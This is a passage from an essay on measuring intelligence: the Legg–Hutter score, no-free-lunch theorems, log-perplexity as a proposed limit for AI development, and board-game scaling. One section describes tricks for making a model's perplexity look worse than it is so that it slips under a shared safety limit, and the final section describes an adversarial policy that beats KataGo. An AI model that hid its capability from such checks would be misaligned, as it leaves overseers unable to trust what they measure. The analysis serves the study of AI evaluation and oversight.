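On another reference machine, the first environment might need a two-bit program and the second a one-bit program. Their weights would then swap. A's score would fall to 0.4875 and B's would rise to 0.6875, although both agents behave as before.

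Choosing a reference machine is like choosing a programming language. A program for chess is long in most languages, but somebody could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the whole game, and chess would then get a large weight.

Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking, but a theorem limits how much it can change K. Any reference machine can run an interpreter, a program that lets it run programs written for another machine, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, however complicated the environment is. That limit is enough for predicting a sequence, because a predictor with the wrong starting weights makes a limited number of extra mistakes before the evidence corrects it. But the score is a weighted sum, and evidence never corrects its weights. A one-bit difference was enough to separate A from B, and a ten-bit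 difference can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

Leike and Hutter show that changing the reference machine can bring AIXI's score close to zero. They take the first action AIXI would choose and construct an environment that gives no reward ever again after that action, and the full reward after any other. They then pick a new reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99% of the weight. The original AIXI now scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The same construction works against any agent whose first action is known.

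Leike and Hutter give a foolish agent a high score by using an environment that stops all reward as soon as an agent does something the foolish agent would not have done. With a suitable reference machine, any computable agent can then come as close to the top score as we like, even one that never does anything. They conclude that the Legg–Hutter score is entirely subjective.

Nobody would choose these machines by accident, because a machine favors an agent that does nothing only if a designer builds that agent's behavior into it. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the complexity of the reference machine, and they expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the scores of highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural and would like to find a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to identify one by how easily other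 machines can simulate it, but the calculation turned out to have no solution. Another idea is to require that the machine be simple to describe, but describing it requires a second machine, which somebody also has to choose.

Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg and Hutter, have since used the score in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report on the future of AI. They treat it as the continuum from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they take to mean roughly the level of a median human, through superintelligence to AIXI. They say that this use is "not literal", but that it helps them think about what happens as the range of tasks widens. A specialized algorithm may do better than AIXI on a few benchmarks, but AIXI eventually does better as the range widens toward all computable tasks, provided that both have the same training data.

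Genewein and colleagues also say that readers who find "all computable tasks" too broad can give extra weight to tasks of present or future human interest, though this requires further assumptions. They accept that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest training a system on as much data as possible from interesting sources. That would help the system overcome bad starting assumptions, but it wouldn't help anyone compare two systems, because the weights in the score would stay the same.

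Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to reliably outperform large groups of experts on virtually every kind of task that interests people. They imagine each group as tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They compare performance task by task, which requires no weights, and don't use the Legg–Hutter score.

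### What the no-free-lunch theorem assumes

Some critics argue that a high score across all environments is impossible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, which The Intrinsic Perspective used to support Kelly. In the version for search, a problem assigns each of a finite set of candidates a value from a finite set. An algorithm checks candidates one at a time, without repeats, and its performance depends only on the values it finds. The theorem is that all algorithms have the same average performance over all possible problems, counted equally. In the version for learning, all methods are equally good on average at predicting values they have not seen, for common ways of counting errors.

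Three boxes are enough to show why. Each box either contains a coin or is empty, so there are eight possible arrangements. Suppose we open two boxes and find a coin in each. Two arrangements are still possible, one with a coin in the third box and one without, so either prediction about the third box is right in one arrangement and wrong in the other. The odds for the third box remain even whatever we find in the first two, so nobody can learn anything about it from them.

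The result depends on counting all arrangements equally. One hundred black or white pixels can form about 10^30 pictures, and nearly all of them look like static. Fewer than one in a thousand has a description at least 11 bits shorter than a plain list of its pixels. In a world where every picture was equally likely, an intelligent agent would have almost no patterns to find.

Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally on average over a finite set of problems if and only if every problem in the set is equally likely and the set is "closed under permutation". A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any problem's values among the candidates gives a problem that is also in the set. The set of all 100-pixel pictures meets this condition, but the set of pictures that show a letter of the alphabet does not, because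 a letter with its pixels shuffled is usually static. With three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets of arrangements are closed under permutation, and with four boxes only 31 of 65,535 are. Igel and Toussaint say that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form such a set. According to *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014), the theorem also fails for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

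Legg and Hutter reply to their critics that the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply to their score, because they don't weight environments equally. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the theorem's assumption of equal weights absurd for any real situation. David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems, thinks this misses the point. He says in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that he never recommended equal weights. Favoring simple problems is an assumption about the world, and the theorem implies that some such assumption is unavoidable.

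He gives the example of two scientists who each test several learning methods on held-back data. One then uses the method that did best, and the other uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the two scientists do equally well. Almost every scientist would still choose the method that did best, so they are assuming something about which problems the world contains. Nobody has managed to write that assumption down precisely.

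So the theorem allows for general intelligence in a world with patterns, but it implies that an agent can be better than others in general only relative to some assumption about which problems are likely. Choosing a reference machine is one way to make that assumption.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that the concept makes no sense because it really refers to human intelligence, which is highly specialized. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they can't hold enough positions in memory.

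Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialize to some extent. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and that such a system can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess.

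LeCun and three co-authors answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people have neither general nor universal intelligence. Even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, it has limited time, memory and attention, and it can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. We feel general, they say, because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

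The argument from all possible functions applies to every brain and computer, so it doesn't show that we are more specialized than other systems. For example, a rule might give a yes or a no for every combination of 300 yes-or-no facts. Most such rules can be stored only as a table with more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, too many for any brain or computer to hold.

Hassabis's argument has a similar weakness. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program given enough time and memory, but nobody would call it intelligent for that reason, because the hard part is finding the right program.

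A more useful sense of "general", between these two, is how wide a range of problems a system can learn to handle with a realistic amount of time and data. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it. Kasparov was more general than Deep Blue in this sense, even though Deep Blue beat him.

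Goldfeder and colleagues want to give up the idea of AGI. They say that a good definition of the field's goal should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that all existing definitions fail. In their view, definitions based on what humans can do are inconsistent because human abilities aren't really general. They reject the Legg–Hutter definition as "not feasible" because no system with finite resources could be strong across all computable environments. They reason that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero.

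That is true if the shares are equal, but a system could spend half its energy on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on. What it learns from one task may also help with others. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that this happens when tasks have a common structure, but warn that tasks can also interfere with one another. An engineering goal should be feasible, but Legg and Hutter were offering a definition, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the end of it. Physicists measure temperature from absolute zero, though no refrigerator can reach it.

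Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. A system would have this intelligence if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. This avoids an endless checklist of abilities and gives credit for learning, which a test of existing skills can miss. But suppose one system learns chess in a day and plumbing in ten days, and another does the reverse. To say which adapts faster overall, we have to decide how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues leave that open, since they restrict the tasks outside the human range to those with "utility", which they say they have not yet defined precisely.

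### Ranking agents without weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the problem with weights can't be fixed. They imagine someone who divides all thinking into types of task, decides how much each type matters, and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56. In their view, there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. A scale based on human abilities would be unfair to other kinds of mind because it would leave out abilities people lack, such as sensing electric fields in water or surviving in most of the universe. They expect any attempt at an unbiased scale to produce many equally plausible composite scores that disagree.

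Leike and Hutter's result supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because even the Legg–Hutter score, the most careful attempt at an unbiased scale, has a different version for each reference machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also say that reducing intelligence to one number discards a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities correlate only weakly. This is less of a problem when comparing current language models, whose benchmark scores correlate strongly, than when comparing people with octopuses.

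Their argument rules out a scale that ranks every pair of agents, but we can rank some pairs, like the human and the chimpanzee, without one. Suppose agent C earns 0.9 in each of the three environments in the earlier example. It does at least as well as A everywhere and better in two environments, and at least as well as B everywhere and better in one, so it ranks above both by dominance. C therefore scores higher than both on any reference machine that gives every environment some weight. The size of C's lead still depends on the weights. C is 0.2 ahead of A with the original weights and 0.3 ahead after the swap.

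Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other when all computable environments count. If two agents ever act differently, some environment rewards what the first one did and punishes what the second one did. The game with the $10 notes is one such environment, since it kills intelligent players and spares dim ones. To rank agents by dominance, we have to leave such environments out and compare agents on a narrower set of tasks, as Good did when he referred to "intellectual activities" and Bostrom did with fields such as science and social skills. Somebody still has to choose the tasks, but this is a smaller decision than choosing exact weights for them, and people who disagree about the weights can often agree on the list.

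A machine that is better at nearly everything can also rank higher on most weightings. Suppose 100 tasks are scored from 0 to 1, and a machine scores 0.3 above the best human on 98 of them and 0.3 below on the other two. The machine ranks higher overall unless those two tasks have at least half of the total weight. If it scores 0.9 below on the two, it ranks higher unless they have at least a quarter. Someone who thinks those two tasks matter that much could reasonably deny that the machine is more intelligent, but few ways of weighting 100 tasks give two of them so much weight.

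Chilson and Schwitzgebel think strange intelligence is much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything. Like Kelly's claim about trade-offs, this is a prediction about engineering, and it could be wrong even if intelligence has no single scale.

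## Text prediction as a yardstick for AI models

Nobody can calculate a Legg–Hutter score exactly. But AIXI, the agent with the highest score, both predicts what will happen and makes plans, and prediction is easy to measure in a language model. The usual measure is log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that rival developers use it to compare their models and to agree on limits.

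### Scoring a prediction

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, we take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

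Suppose a model has read "return" in the line of code "return x + y". It gives "x" a probability of 0.5, then "+" 0.25, then "y" 0.8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, 0.77, is the log-perplexity, where lower is better. A token given a probability of 1 adds nothing to the total, a token given 0.01 adds 4.6, and a token given 0 makes the score infinite.

Log-perplexity is measured in nats, which use natural logarithms where bits use base 2. One bit is about 0.69 nats. Unlike IQ or the Epoch Capabilities Index, log-perplexity has a true zero and a constant unit, so it is a ratio scale of error on a particular text. But a model with half the error isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

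### Prediction and compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that storing a token takes as many bits as the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability. The three tokens in the example need 1, 2 and 0.32 bits, or about 3.3 in all.

A method called arithmetic coding gets very close to this figure. It represents the text as a stretch of a line from 0 to 1. The model gave "x" half of the probability, so "x" gets half of the line, from 0 to 0.5. Then "+" gets a quarter of that half, from 0 to 0.125, and "y" gets 80% of that quarter, from 0 to 0.1. The sender transmits a number from the final stretch. A receiver with the same model divides the line in the same way, finds which stretches contain the number, and recovers the text. Four binary digits are enough, because every number that starts with 0.0000 in binary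 is below 0.1 in decimal. Ordinary storage would use 48 bits for the same six characters, counting spaces.

A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If a compressor uses 3 bits for one continuation and 5 bits for another, we can read those lengths as probabilities of 1/8 and 1/32.

Some researchers treat text prediction as a measure of intelligence because a model can keep improving its predictions only by taking into account more of whatever produced the text. If a page says "17 × 23 =", a model that knows only that a three-digit number comes next might give the right answer a probability of 1/900, for a loss of 6.8 nats. A model that can multiply has almost no loss. Knowing grammar, facts about the world or what a programmer intends lowers the loss in the same way. According to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for training models, the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 thought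 of training as compression and connected it with Solomonoff induction, the ideal method of prediction that AIXI uses.

The scale is no use for ranking people against machines, however, because a system can be much better than people at predicting text while being much worse at most other things. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had people predict the next token of ordinary internet text. The people were consistently worse at it than GPT-3 Ada, a small language model that could do very little of what people can do.

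### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that modern AI techniques are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large amount of data. This process, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers then train the base model further to follow instructions and reason at length, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Pachocki wants developers to compare base models by log-perplexity and use the comparison in shared safety standards. They would agree on common limits and not cross each one until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a particular milestone.

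OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5 it has used its own internal code as the test text and kept that code out of training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The code has to stay out of training because a model that had memorized it would get a nearly perfect score even if it was bad at predicting new text.

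overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures, which are in the second column below. The third column converts each one to a typical probability, meaning the probability that would give the same score if the model gave it to every correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
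|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

These small differences add up over a long text. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 nats per token lowers the total by 15 nats over 100 tokens, which makes a typical 100-token passage about three million times more probable.

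The score alone isn't enough to tell what a model can do. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8. OpenAI learned this by building the models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki is therefore extrapolating from a few cases when he says what he expects between 0.68 and 0.70. Nothing in the mathematics of prediction singles out that range. It includes the point where the model needs exactly one bit per token, but that is a coincidence of the units and of how OpenAI splits its code into tokens.

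### The faster decline in 2026

Two days after the essay appeared, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis of the 13 models in OpenAI's data. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

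One explanation is that AI now speeds up the research that makes models better at prediction. A LessWrong user suggests a more ordinary one in *gw's Shortform* (2026). OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the same trouble explains both the slow decline before 2026 and the fast decline after it, and the decline should slow again once OpenAI has caught up. The scores so far fit both explanations.

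The measurements may also be part of the reason. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artifact, and that OpenAI admits its held-out text is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

### Progress that the score misses

In an essay, Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning before answering does not lower a model's log-perplexity. The score depends on the probabilities the base model gives to the next token without reasoning first, so working through a problem in a thousand tokens of notes does not improve it.

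Models with nearly the same log-perplexity can differ widely in capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4, 2026, and published Anthropic's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. His comparison includes three OpenAI models with a log-perplexity of about 0.904. GPT-4o, which answers without reasoning first, scores 127 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The reasoning model o1 scores 142.5, as The Rupture Brief reports, and its successor o3 scores 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

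Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During those years, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise nearly twice as fast, which Epoch AI says roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. In 2026, log-perplexity started to fall much faster, while the index stayed on its earlier trend. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which might explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

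A change of scale might explain the 2026 mismatch, since equal steps in log-perplexity need not be equal steps on the index. But GPT-4o and o3 have about the same value on one measure and very different values on the other, which no change of scale can explain, so at least two quantities are involved. Intelligence in the instrumental sense includes planning and choosing means as well as prediction, so a model that has learned which steps to take in a long problem has more of it. This counts against a reply Pachocki could make, that the base models are equally intelligent and o3 harnesses its intelligence better.

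In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured this kind of progress in 19 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and test. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated each base model's log-perplexity and fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from log-perplexity and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. If two models had equal log-perplexity and were released a year apart, it predicted a score 6.9 points higher for the later one. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed log-perplexity was 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

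If the result applies to the leading labs, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on log-perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller, because labs that couldn't improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. Every model in the study was a reasoning model, so the 52% also leaves out the jump from models like GPT-4o to those like o1.

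Kaplan mainly worries that a limit would cause the same shift of effort. If developers agreed to stop improving base models, they would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. They could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. Kaplan would use several measures together, along with independent testers and evaluators who work inside the labs. Pachocki has not given up the idea. In an MIT Technology Review interview published three days after Kaplan's reply, he argued that perplexity is still better than benchmarks, which are open to interpretation and can be gamed. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) summarizes the interview.

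### Comparing and cheating

The score also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. The model in the first example gave the whole continuation "x + y" a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, so its total error was 2.3 nats, or 0.77 for each of the three tokens. A model that split the same characters into four tokens and gave the whole continuation the same probability would have a log-perplexity of 0.58, although its prediction would be no better. GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, generally into fewer, longer tokens, so unless OpenAI corrected for the change, its graph may understate how much GPT-4o improved.

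This problem is easy to solve by dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens. Ivanov made a correction of this kind. A harder problem is that OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code, and one company's code may be easier to predict than the other's. They could agree on a shared text, but both would have to keep it out of their training data.

A test on code might also favor recent models, because developers now train them on more code. Ivanov checked this with three collections of text (web, code and miscellaneous), all written after the models' training data ended. Scores on the three collections correlated strongly, and the 52% figure changed little from one collection to another. One number summarizes the differences in language models' prediction skill fairly well, as it does for their benchmark scores.

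A limit would give developers a reason to make their models look worse than they are, the opposite of the incentive on a benchmark. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but can still be as capable as we like. A subtler trick would be to give half of the model's probability at every step to a token that never occurs. This halves the probability of every real token and adds 0.69 to the log-perplexity. A model at 0.69 would then score 1.38, much worse than GPT-3.5, and its developer could remove the extra token at any time to restore the original model. An inspector could easily catch this trick but might miss others. Kaplan thinks scrutiny from regulators might deter such tricks.

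### The lowest possible score

Log-perplexity also has a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove. Suppose a text records the tosses of a fair coin. A model that gives heads and tails 50% each pays 0.69 nats per toss. A model that always gives heads 90% pays 0.11 when it is right and 2.30 when it is wrong, an average of 1.20. On average, no other probabilities can do better than 50% each. For text in general:

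average error = randomness of the text + penalty for wrong probabilities

The first term is the text's entropy. The second is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise, so entropy is the lowest average score a model can get on new text. It is also the smallest average number of bits that any compression method can use to store the text. A model can score lower on a particular text by luck or by having memorized it.

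Real text contains many random choices. A programmer may name a variable "total" or "sum" for no reason that anyone could find in the preceding code. Some of this randomness is only missing information. Someone who knew the programmer's habits could predict the name better, so the lowest achievable prediction error depends on what the predictor gets to read.

Nobody can calculate the floor for real text directly, because that would require the true probabilities. Researchers estimate it from the way that scores level off. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

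loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the second and third terms are 0.08 and 0.16, so the total is about 1.94. Both terms shrink toward zero as the model and its training data grow, but the 1.69 remains. The 1.69 is a rough estimate, and a later refit to the same experiments gave 1.82. Neither figure applies to OpenAI's code, which is a more predictable kind of text.

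How much of the possible improvement OpenAI has made depends on where the floor is. Log-perplexity fell by 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76. That drop would be 59% of the improvement possible after GPT-3.5 if the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, but only 33% if it were 0.30.

A model exactly at the floor for all the text that people write would assign the right probability to each possible next step in a physicist's argument or a programmer's work. It would even have some abilities that no author has, because predicting text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2023. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and then write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model has to factor the product.

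A model near the floor but not at it could lack important abilities. Suppose a skill affects one token in a million and raises the probability the model gives that token from 1% to 90%. The skill improves the model's average score by 0.0000045 nats, less than a ten-thousandth of the step from 0.76 to 0.70. Most of the score comes from common tokens, so two models could be almost equally close to the floor even if only one of them could do original research in neuroscience.

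Even a base model that predicted text as well as possible would not necessarily give the best answers. It predicts what the author would write, so it should predict more bugs after a beginner's buggy code. It also could not reliably predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done, unless the result follows from the text it was trained on or given. Predicting text also doesn't involve choosing actions to reach a goal, although further training can add that skill.

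The floor therefore limits prediction, not intelligence. A perfect predictor of club players' chess moves would have reached the floor for their games, but if it played the moves it predicted, it would blunder about as often as they do. A strong chess program would predict the same games badly because it would expect better moves, but it would beat the perfect predictor almost every time.

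## Chess, Go and checkers: what more speed buys

Board games let us separate speed from quality. We can measure how well a program plays, how much time it uses and, in a few games, how far it is from perfect play. We can also run two programs on the same computer for the same time, so that any difference in results comes from how they choose their moves.

### Elo ratings

Chess players measure skill with a system that Arpad Elo designed. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's average score per game should be:

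expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 0.316), or 0.76, per game. Over 100 games, the stronger player should score about 76 points, for example from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings matter.

According to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012), an average club player is rated around 1500, and players above 2000 are strong at a national level. Garry Kasparov's peak rating was 2851. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives Rybka 1.2 as the first program with a higher rating, having reached 2902 on a Swedish list in 2006. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but one match is too short to show who has the higher rating.

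### A millionfold speed-up

The simplest way for a computer to play chess is brute force. The program tries every move, every reply to each move, and so on. When it runs out of time, it evaluates the positions it has reached, for example by counting the pieces. It then works backward, assuming each side chooses its best move.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. Looking ahead one half-move (a move by one player) means examining 35 positions, two half-moves means 35², or 1,225, and four means 35⁴, or about 1.5 million. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by 35, so a computer a million times faster searches only about four half-moves further.

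Programs can search deeper with a method called alpha-beta pruning. Suppose a program has found that move A leaves it a pawn ahead after the best reply. It then looks at move B and finds that the opponent's first reply wins the program's queen. It can drop B without checking the other 34 replies, because B is already worse than A. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) notes that this doesn't change which move the program finally chooses. If the program always examined the best moves first, it could look four half-moves ahead by evaluating 2,449 positions instead of 1.5 million. Perfect pruning roughly doubles the depth a program can reach, so a millionfold speed-up would then add about eight half-moves.

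*On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* describes an experiment in which searching one half-move deeper added about 200 Elo points on average. Over decades in which computers became exponentially faster, the strength of chess programs rose roughly linearly.

A program can also get stronger without a faster computer. Suppose it looks four half-moves ahead and counts pieces, but its opponent can force checkmate a few moves later. A faster computer might look far enough ahead to see the checkmate, but a program that recognized its king was in danger might avoid it without looking further. In 2020 the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, began using a small neural network to evaluate positions. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived wiki page, puts the early gain at around 100 Elo points. A contributor to *Multi-Threading at Root*, a thread on a computer chess forum,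 estimates that doubling a program's speed adds 50 to 80 points. By these figures, the better evaluation helped about as much as a computer two and a half to four times as fast.

Better judgment about which moves to examine can be worth much more. The same contributor estimates that each extra half-move multiplies Stockfish's work by only about 1.8, because Stockfish barely searches moves that seem bad. At that rate, a millionfold speed-up adds more than 23 half-moves. These are not quite as valuable as half-moves from brute force, since Stockfish sometimes skips a good move. But how much a program gains from speed still depends on how well it chooses which moves to examine.

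### Returns to thinking and training

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, measured how one chess program improves with more thinking. The program is modeled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. The program's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search tests the suggestions by following the most promising lines. Braun trained the program for two and a half days on eight graphics processors, then played 100-game matches against versions of Stockfish with a fixed amount of search.

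| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating is uncertain by about 50 points, and they aren't directly comparable with human ratings, but the gains clearly shrink. A smaller network from the same project reached only 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, slightly below the full network with 1,000. Searches with a smaller network take less time, so the difference in computing is not quite a hundredfold, but the comparison shows how much search a better network can replace.

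Other chess programs also gain less from extra time when they already have a lot of it. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, a forum contributor fitted a formula to results for the program Komodo. Doubling its time added about 94 Elo points at one and a half seconds per move, 67 at 15 seconds and 46 at about three minutes, which is tournament speed.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) compares thinking time with training in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex is useful for this because researchers can change the size of the board, and the program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 networks on seven board sizes and gave perfect play a rating of 0, so weaker players had negative ratings.

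Each tenfold increase in training computing added about 500 points until the networks reached perfect play. An agent with twice as much computing as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a very simple game where each player draws one random number for every unit of computing and the highest number wins. Perhaps extra computing in Hex mostly gives an agent more chances to find a good strategy, though Jones says the matching odds could be a coincidence.

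Jones also found that ten times as much training could replace about 15 times as much search during a game. With that extra training, an agent that normally searched 64 positions per move could search about four and play equally well. A faster computer can therefore improve the quality of play as well as its speed, if someone uses it to train a better network. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago.

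Language models that reason before answering show a similar pattern. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it reported that the model's accuracy on competition mathematics rose fairly steadily each time training or thinking time grew by a constant factor. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so this pattern must also end.

### Perfect play

Skill at checkers has a known limit. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They first worked backward from finished games to find the correct result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion positions. They then searched forward from the start until they reached positions they had already solved. The proof could skip nearly all of the roughly 5 × 10^20 possible positions, because showing that a player can avoid losing requires only one good reply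 to each of the opponent's moves.

No intelligence, however great, can do better than draw against a program that follows this proof. The best humans were already nearly unbeatable. Marion Tinsley, a longtime world champion, lost only a handful of games in more than 40 years. A more intelligent player could still win more often than Tinsley against ordinary opponents by luring them into more mistakes.

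Nobody has solved chess, but most experts think it is also a draw. The best programs are rated hundreds of points above any human, so people are not at the ceiling, though the programs may be fairly close to it. Endgame tables list the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. According to *Useful data*, a copy of a page from the Stockfish project's wiki, using these tables added about 15 points to old versions of Stockfish but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15, which must already have played most of those endings correctly. In *Doubling of time control*, a forum thread from 2016, a contributor extrapolated from the results of Komodo playing against itself and estimated that at a rating of about 3700 to 3800, every game would be a draw and more time would gain nothing.

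Some chess programmers think the best programs have almost reached that point. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a forum thread from March 2026, one contributor says that doubling a program's speed was once worth about 70 Elo points and is now worth almost nothing, but another disputes this. Stockfish 17.1, released in 2025, was still up to 20 Elo points stronger than its predecessor. Even a long run of draws can't prove that two players are perfect, because they may share blind spots and miss each other's mistakes.

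Go is harder to judge. Nobody has solved it on a full-sized board, and its usual scoring rules prevent draws, so programmers can't use the number of draws as a clue. But there is direct evidence that the best Go programs can be very far from perfect in some positions.

### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from the attacker's own moves. It could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the network's internal settings.

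An early version of the attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new attacker with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often didn't fall until one move before the capture.

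KataGo is much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, but the attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. More search helped KataGo, though it still lost 82% of 50 games when it searched a million positions per move and 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million, while the attacker searched only 600. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

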